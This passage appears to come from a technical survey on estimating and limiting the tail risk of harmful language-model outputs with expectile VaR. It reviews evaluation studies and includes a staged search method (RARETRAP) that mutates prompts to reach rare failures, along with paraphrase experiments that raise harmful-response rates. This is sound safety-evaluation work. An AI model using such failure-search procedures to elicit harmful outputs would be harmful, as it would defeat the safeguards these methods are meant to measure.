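To get expectile VaR from these results, the evaluator should average the per-query estimates over the prompt distribution to get p, and only then apply the formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval no longer applies, because the failures have unequal weights. The evaluator can instead re-estimate p on many random resamples of the prompts and outputs, take the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates, and apply the formula to its endpoints.

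Importance sampling removes only part of the uncertainty in p. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, so that p is 0.0001. A test of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none of the bad ones. The estimate would then be 0, even if the evaluator knew the exact failure rate on each of the 300 prompts. Unless nearly all prompts have tiny failure rates, measuring those rates more precisely does little to improve the estimate of expectile VaR, and testing more prompts is often more useful.

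### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from prompts that a test doesn't include. They measure the failure rate r for each of perhaps 1,000 queries and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln r). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

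For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have failure rates of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have rates of at least 0.001. As the threshold rate r rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, −ln r falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its previous value. If each further tenfold increase in rarity also multiplies −ln r by 0.75, the threshold is 0.0056 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries and 0.021 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

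They tested forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. For safety, how often forecasts are too low matters as much as their average error, because a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is.

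Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and a keyword check instead. In 75% of cases, its forecasts were right about whether the highest failure rate would exceed one half.

Putting the highest failure rate into the formula in place of p would give the expectile VaR of the worst query alone. Their forecast of the chance of at least one failure among many queries is closer to what expectile VaR requires. It combines the measured failure rates with the extrapolated ones for the riskiest queries, and the average of that combined distribution would be an estimate of p.

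Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 20. When the chance is small, it is almost proportional to p, so an estimate of p could be wrong by a similar factor. If the true p were 0.0001, the expectile VaR at 0.99 would be 0.0098, but an estimate of p 20 times too low would give 0.0005, and one 20 times too high would give 0.17. Such an estimate may be accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem that testing missed, but it is too rough to check whether the expectile VaR is within a limit.

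The line depends on only ten queries, so a different evaluation set can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues add that an evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme queries behave. They tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, while a real deployment could be millions of times larger.

They also suggested using importance sampling to measure the per-prompt rates with less computation, and *Estimating Tail Risks* later did so. That study used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries to estimate the distribution of per-prompt rates, and closely predicted the highest rates in the other 70%. It used the observed distribution directly, without extrapolating along a line, so this method could not have predicted rates higher than any in its evaluation set.

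### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searches for rare failures in stages. It is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. RARETRAP needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and score the severity of each response.
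2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting a new one only if its response also reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the responses count as failures.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last factor is the share of failures in the final set. Without these factors, the procedure would only find failures, as ordinary red-teaming does. The rule for accepting changes keeps the prompts representative of those in the original distribution that reach the threshold.

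In one test, a failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate of p was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number of responses would have found about one failure. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the estimate was 0.0131. The study reports only these probabilities, which convert to expectile VaRs of 0.032 and 0.57 at level 0.99.

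RARETRAP also reached the failures on all ten open-weight models, for both very long and very repetitive responses. On four configurations, the average of five runs fell inside the Clopper–Pearson interval from plain sampling. The study does not claim that its estimates are accurate for probabilities much smaller than those in this comparison. It also warns that ties between scores can bias the estimate. The results were sensitive to settings such as the number of random values behind each prompt. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate was 0.0033 at one setting and 0.013 with twice as many values. With half the original number, the run produced no estimate after six stages.

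Long and repetitive responses waste computing resources, but they are not harmful in the usual sense. Applying the method to harm would require a graded score, because a yes/no failure indicator provides no intermediate thresholds. The harm judge in *Estimating Tail Risks* has only five possible scores, so many responses would tie. A judge that output a continuous probability of harm would be more suitable, provided that responses with higher scores were closer to failures.

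### When the prompt distribution changes

Each of these methods estimates p for a particular distribution of prompts, and p can change greatly with that distribution. RARETRAP builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The estimate of p for very long responses from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 0.545 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.0093 when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. The corresponding expectile VaRs at level 0.99 are 0.99 and 0.48. The study presents its probabilities as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

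Even small changes in wording can change a model's failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to bypass the tested models' safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 0.00000093 with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase.

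An evaluator who tested only the original wording would report an expectile VaR at 0.99 of about 0.0001 for this question. If users chose equally among the original and its 25 paraphrases, the average failure rate would be at least 0.19/26 = 0.0073, and expectile VaR would be at least 0.42. The odds of failure across all 26 wordings are nearly 8,000 times higher than for the original alone. Setting τ = 0.99 multiplies the odds by only 99, which is far too little to allow for that difference.

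This is an extreme example on a single question, and over a whole set of queries some paraphrases would be safer than the originals. But no confidence interval would have revealed the problem, because an interval covers only the sampling error for the distribution the evaluator chose. Collecting ten times as many outputs for the original wording would have made the estimate more precise but no more relevant to what users ask.

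## Graded harm, per-prompt failure rates and the studies that measure tails

For a single yes/no loss, expectile VaR just restates the failure probability. It can add information when the loss takes more than two values, as with a prompt's failure rate, the number of failures in a batch, or a graded harm score.

### Failure rates that differ between prompts

Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of outputs. Model A fails at that rate on every prompt. Model B fails on 10% of its outputs to 1% of prompts, and never on the rest. If each output comes from a fresh prompt, both models have an expectile VaR of 0.090 at level 0.99, because both fail with probability p = 0.001.

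Now let the loss be the per-prompt failure rate. Model A's loss is always 0.001, so every risk measure gives 0.001. Model B's loss is 0.1 for 1% of prompts and 0 for the other 99%. Its VaR at 99% is therefore 0, and its ES is 0.1. For expectile VaR, the balance equation is

99 × 0.01 × (0.1 − e) = 0.99 × e

which gives e = 0.05. The table adds two more models with the same overall failure rate.

| Model | Failures | VaR | ES | Expectile VaR |
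|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% of outputs to every prompt | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 1% of outputs to 10% of prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0092 |
| B | 10% of outputs to 1% of prompts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| D | every output to 0.1% of prompts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 |

Failures become more concentrated from the top of the table to the bottom, and only expectile VaR rises at every step. VaR falls to 0 for the two most concentrated models. ES is the same for B and D because it averages over the worst 1% of prompts, where their total failure is equal. ES at 99.9% would separate them (0.1 against 1), but an evaluator would have to know in advance which level to use.

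Using per-prompt rates also makes expectile VaR a more realistic stress test, because users choose only the prompts. If model B's bad prompts became 99 times as common relative to the others, they would make up half of traffic and the failure rate would be 5%, which is the expectile VaR in the table. The figure of 0.090 is right only for model D, where each prompt either always fails or never fails.

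The drawback is that evaluators have to estimate each prompt's failure rate, and sampling noise makes failures look more concentrated in certain prompts than they are. With 100 samples per prompt from model A, about 90% of prompts would show no failures and most of the others would show one, an apparent rate of 1%. The expectile VaR of these observed rates would be about 0.0096, nearly ten times the true value. With 10,000 samples per prompt, it would still be about 0.0016. Evaluators therefore need a great many samples per prompt, or a statistical model that separates noise from real differences between prompts.

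*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has some of the data that such a calculation would need. It counts an output as harmful if a judge scores it 0.75 or more out of 1, so the loss for each output is binary, but the rate of harmful outputs for each query is graded. With a few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples the order reversed. After 10,000 samples per query, Qwen had given at least one harmful response to 63.9% of queries, about ten percentage points below Llama's share.

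This is good evidence that the distribution of per-prompt rates can matter when comparing real models. However, the share of queries with at least one failure counts a query that fails once in 10,000 samples the same as one that fails half the time. The expectile VaR of the per-query rates would count the second query far more heavily. Either model might have the higher expectile VaR, since the shares do not measure how high the rates are.

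### Counting failures in a batch

A developer may also want to know how many failures to expect in a batch of outputs. Take 1,000 independent outputs with p = 0.001. The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which gives these probabilities:

| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.37% |

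The chance of three or fewer failures is 98.1%, and the chance of four or fewer is 99.6%, so the VaR at 99% is 4. The worst 1% of batches consists of the 0.37% with five or more failures and another 0.63% with exactly four. These batches average about 4.43 failures, which is the ES.

Expectile VaR is the mean plus 98 times the average excess over the expectile itself. The average excess over 3 is 0.02334, and the chance of four or more failures is 0.01899, so for a value of e between 3 and 4 the equation is

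e = 1 + 98 × (0.02334 − 0.01899 × (e − 3))

The solution is about 3.10. A review team that can handle 3.1 failures per batch would have an average spare capacity of 2.12 failures and an average overload of 0.021, a ratio of 99. This is the gain–loss interpretation from finance, and it makes sense here because staff time, like money, can be held in reserve.

The example assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be. An agent can repeat a mistake throughout a task, and many users can copy the same jailbreak. In the next table, the average stays at one failure per batch and only the clustering changes. In the second row, failures come in groups of ten and the groups occur independently. In the last row, one batch in 1,000 fails completely and the others have no failures.

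| Failures | VaR | ES | Expectile VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 4.43 | 3.10 |
| In groups of ten | 10 | 14.8 | 9.59 |
| Whole batch at once | 0 | 100 | 90.2 |

When failures are independent, the choice of measure matters little, and even less in larger batches. For a million outputs with 1,000 expected failures, all three measures lie between about 1,050 and 1,090. Clustering matters far more than the choice between ES and expectile VaR, although VaR completely misses the most extreme clustering.

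### Studies that measure graded harm

An October 2026 search of preprints found no study that applies expectile VaR to language model outputs, though the search was too narrow to rule one out. The newest expectile paper it found, *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), is about financial forecasting and links expectiles to ordinary VaR and ES. The closest evidence on language models therefore comes from studies that used other tail measures, mostly on graded scores.

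An early example is *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023. The paper argues against the mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that counts how often a model beats its rivals but ignores how much it loses by. It proposes second-order stochastic dominance instead. In terms of losses, one model dominates another if its ES is no higher than the other's at every level. Expectile VaR is the largest mixture of the mean and ES that its weight ratio allows, so the dominant model's expectile VaR is also no higher for any τ of at least one half.

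One study compared 12 models on following instructions, using eight automatic metrics and 5,000 test examples. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by the dominance tests. The study also compared five models on toxicity, with about 200,000 completions from each. On the full set of prompts, ranking the models by second-order dominance gave the same order as ranking them by quantiles alone. Scoring each completion together with its prompt, rather than on its own, made more difference and moved Falcon 40B from fourth to second.

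Expectile VaR could have quantified the comparison between two models when neither dominated the other, but it would not have restored information that the metrics had already lost. Nitsure and colleagues converted each metric to a percentile before combining them, so an output far worse than all the others got almost the same value as one only slightly worse. With a yes/no loss, the method reduces to comparing failure rates, because the model with the lower rate always dominates.

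*SHARP* applied ES more directly, to eleven models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each response for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which covers problems such as false or overconfident claims. The method turned their judgements into four harm scores between 0 and 1 and combined them as

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

The loss was −ln(1 − H), with a tiny adjustment to keep it finite. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give H = 0.64 and a loss of 1.02. Each model's main result was the CVaR of this loss at 95%, the average over roughly the worst 45 prompts. The table gives the results for six of the models.

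| Model | Mean loss | CVaR of the loss | CVaR of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The results in *SHARP* only weakly support its conclusion that averages hide large differences in the tail. Ranking the eleven models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and even that difference could be noise. Bootstrap tests, which recalculated the results on random resamples of the prompts, could separate only 80% of the pairs, and most of the uncertain pairs were neighbours in the ranking. The model-level results also contain no pair that matches the abstract's claim of more than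 twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk. In those results, any two models whose CVaRs differ by a factor of two have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

Another difficulty is that *SHARP* treats its scores as meaningful only for ordering responses, but CVaR averages them and so depends on the distances between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower CVaR than Qwen3 when the loss is −ln(1 − H) but a higher one when the loss is H, although both scales put the responses in the same order. VaR avoids this problem because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same response at each quantile. Expectile VaR also depends on the distances between scores, so an evaluator should use it only if the harm scale has a defensible zero and units.

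The published figures also set limits on expectile VaR. At a level of 0.95, its excess over the mean must be between 47% and 95% of the excess of ES, by the same argument that gives 49% and 99% at a level of 0.99. That puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 0.88 and 1.61, still the lowest of the eleven. Gemini 1.5 Pro would be between 1.90 and 3.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 2.03 and 3.61, so their order would depend on the individual scores, but the overall ranking would probably change little. Like CVaR, expectile VaR could be divided among the four kinds of harm, because it is a weighted average of the losses.

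The study took one response per prompt, so its data can't distinguish a prompt that always produces harm from one that happened to produce it once. The three judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and the first two were also among the models under test. *SHARP* acknowledges both limits and adds that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer. Using a different risk measure would not fix any of these problems.

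### Whether the shape of the tail matters

Two models can have the same mean and ES but differ further out in the tail, as models B and D do. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used the tail index to test whether such differences show up in toxicity scores. The index is positive when the chance of an extreme score falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, zero when it falls exponentially, and negative when the scores have an upper limit. For a Pareto-like tail, the index is 1 divided by the tail exponent.

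Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and the loss was a graded toxicity score between 0 and 1 that the classifier Detoxify gave each completion. Before these runs, Zhou fixed the rules for a positive result. Two models had to be nearly equal in mean toxicity and in the average of their worst 10% of completions, but their tail indices had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. There were also checks on sample size, on the fit of the statistical model and on whether the estimates stayed stable when the tail threshold changed.

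None of the six pairs of models passed. The more useful part of the study is the series of false positives that the checks caught:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.
- On Detoxify's own scale, the tail indices were between 0.91 and 1.21, which suggests extremely heavy tails. But an index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. After a logit transformation, which removes the upper limit, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.
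- At one of the five thresholds, a pair of models seemed to differ by 0.139. The result disappeared at nearby thresholds.

The negative result is less conclusive. Only one pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, was similar enough in mean and ES for a fair comparison, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the required 0.10. In simulations with a true difference of exactly 0.10, the test passed only about 46% of the time. Zhou also changed the scale and the main threshold after seeing the data, though no pair passed all the checks at any of the five thresholds. The study gives good reason to distrust estimates of tail shape from small samples, but it doesn't show that the models' tails have the same shape.

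Expectile VaR would have allowed a simpler comparison, since it requires no model of the tail and can differ between language models with the same mean and ES. An evaluator should not choose τ for a toxicity score with the rule from finance that matches expectiles to VaR, because that rule uses the tail exponent, which a score with an upper limit of 1 does not have.

### Keeping tail risk within a limit

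Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, went beyond measurement and used a tail measure to decide which outputs a model may give. Their method builds on conformal risk control, a family of techniques that use a sample of labelled data to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It has five steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt in a sample. Have people rate how harmful each response is, and have a classifier score it too.
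2. For a given cut-off, keep only the responses that the classifier scores below it. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses that remain, or zero if none do.
3. Estimate the chosen risk measure of this loss over all the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Pick the highest cut-off at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the target, provided that it also does so at every lower cut-off.
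5. In use, keep sampling responses to a new prompt until the classifier scores one below the cut-off.

They tested this on the toxicity of Llama 2 7B, with 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. The risk measures were VaR and CVaR at levels of 50%, 75% and 90%, with targets between 0.15 and 0.35. CVaR stayed within its target on the remaining prompts. When the classifier agreed less with the human ratings, the method needed more samples to find an acceptable response.

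The loss was graded, and no people took part in the experiment. Detoxify supplied the "human" ratings, and retrained copies of it served as the classifier. Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but their main theorem applies only in the limit as the number of prompts grows. It also assumes that the loss has a continuous distribution, which rules out a yes/no failure indicator. Their own loss violates this assumption too when the cut-off leaves some prompts with no acceptable responses, because all of those prompts have a loss of exactly zero.

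The theorem covers distortion risk measures, including ES, which are averages of VaR over different levels with weights fixed in advance. The formula for the margin requires these fixed weights. Expectile VaR lacks them, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

One way round this is to control the comonotonically additive measure that Delbaen identified, which is a distortion measure. Let g(p) be the expectile VaR of a failure indicator, kp / (1 + (k − 1)p). For any loss that is never negative, define

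D(L) = ∫ g(P(L > x)) dx, with x running from 0 upwards

If g(p) were simply p, this integral would be the mean. With the g above, D has two properties that make it useful.

It agrees with expectile VaR on yes/no losses. For a failure indicator, P(L > x) is p when x is between 0 and 1, and zero when x is 1 or more, so the integral is g(p).

D is also never below expectile VaR on graded losses. A harm score from 0 to 5 is the sum of five yes/no losses, one for whether the score is at least 1, one for whether it is at least 2, and so on up to 5. D is the sum of the expectile VaRs of these five losses. Expectile VaR is subadditive, so the expectile VaR of the whole score cannot exceed D. The same argument works for scores with decimals if the steps are small enough.

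Delbaen proves the inequality for all bounded losses. He also shows that D never exceeds the expectile VaR whose weight ratio is k² instead of k, though this bound is loose. For k = 99, that expectile has a τ of about 0.9999.

D is also never above ES at the same level, because g(p) never exceeds the ES of a failure indicator. The table shows how close the bounds are in three examples. The first uses the ten harm scores, of which eight are 0, one is 1 and one is 5.

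| Loss | Level | Expectile VaR | D | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harm scores | 0.9 | 2.56 | 2.69 | 5 |
| Failures in 1,000 independent outputs | 0.99 | 3.10 | 3.85 | 4.43 |
| Model B's per-prompt failure rates | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

For the ten scores, the chance of a score above x is 0.2 for x between 0 and 1 and 0.1 for x between 1 and 5, so D = g(0.2) + 4 × g(0.1) = 0.69 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.69.

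D is a weighted average of quantiles in which VaR at level u has weight k / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − u))². The weight rises smoothly from 1/k at u = 0 to k at u = 1 and does not depend on the loss, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to D when the loss is continuous. A developer who keeps D within a limit therefore keeps expectile VaR within it too. Keeping ES within the limit has the same effect but is stricter than necessary. For example, if a model's ES at 0.9 is below 0.15, so is its expectile VaR at 0.9.

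A simpler route follows from the balance equation, and it doesn't require a distortion measure at all. Expectile VaR is at most c exactly when

k × E[(L − c)+] − E[(c − L)+] ≤ 0

The left side is an ordinary average over outputs. An output with a loss above c contributes k(L − c), and one with a loss below c contributes L − c, which is negative. A limit on expectile VaR is therefore a limit on a mean. Earlier versions of conformal risk control already handle means and don't need a continuous loss. Each output's contribution never falls as its loss rises, so raising the cut-off can only increase the average, as these methods require.

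If the limit is 0.05 at τ = 0.99 and harm scores run from 0 to 1, an output that scores 1 contributes 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 and one that scores 0 contributes −0.05. It therefore takes 1,881 harmless outputs to offset one fully harmful output. An evaluator could use a similar method for ES by fixing the threshold m in the ES minimisation formula beforehand, but a poor choice of m would make the limit too strict. Expectile VaR avoids this choice because the limit c is itself the threshold.

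For rare failures, the choice of statistical method can matter more than the risk measure. Chen and colleagues also tried methods that put an upper bound on every quantile at once. These methods also give an upper bound on expectile VaR, because raising every quantile of a loss can't lower its expectile VaR. But with 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simplest of them has to allow for 1.75% of prompts having the worst possible loss. At τ = 0.99, its upper bound on expectile VaR would be at least 0.64, even if every response were harmless. For a yes/no loss, the exact binomial method would give an upper bound of 0.047 from the same 6,000 harmless responses.

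### Training models to avoid bad outcomes

Researchers have also used tail measures in training. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to increase its average reward, as scored by a model of human preferences. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, which instead increases the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. That fraction is fixed during training, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to train another one.

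Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the share as an input. During training, they drew the share at random from a range, and a small network predicted the reward at the edge of the tail. They ran their main experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further ones on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each share. Changing the model's parameters according to the share also gave more reliable control than stating the share in the prompt.

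Both methods apply CVaR to graded rewards, calculating it for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. With a yes/no penalty, this order would favour models whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts, which is undesirable because users could repeat those prompts. Suppose the objective is to minimise the average failure rate among the worst 1% of responses to each prompt. Model A fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, so a tenth of its worst 1% of responses are failures and its average is 0.1. Model B fails 10% of the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The worst 1% of responses to each bad prompt are all failures, so its average over all prompts is 0.01. Model B therefore scores ten times better, although both models fail equally often overall.

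The objective would also not reward a small improvement on B's bad prompts. If their failure rate fell from 10% to 2%, the worst 1% of responses to each one would still all be failures. Expectile VaR at 0.99 would reward the improvement, because it would fall from 0.92 to 0.67 for each of those prompts. But its average over all prompts would still favour model B, at 0.0092 compared with 0.090 for model A. To penalise concentrated failures, developers would have to calculate each prompt's failure rate first and then apply expectile VaR across prompts, which gives 0.05 for B and 0.001 for A.
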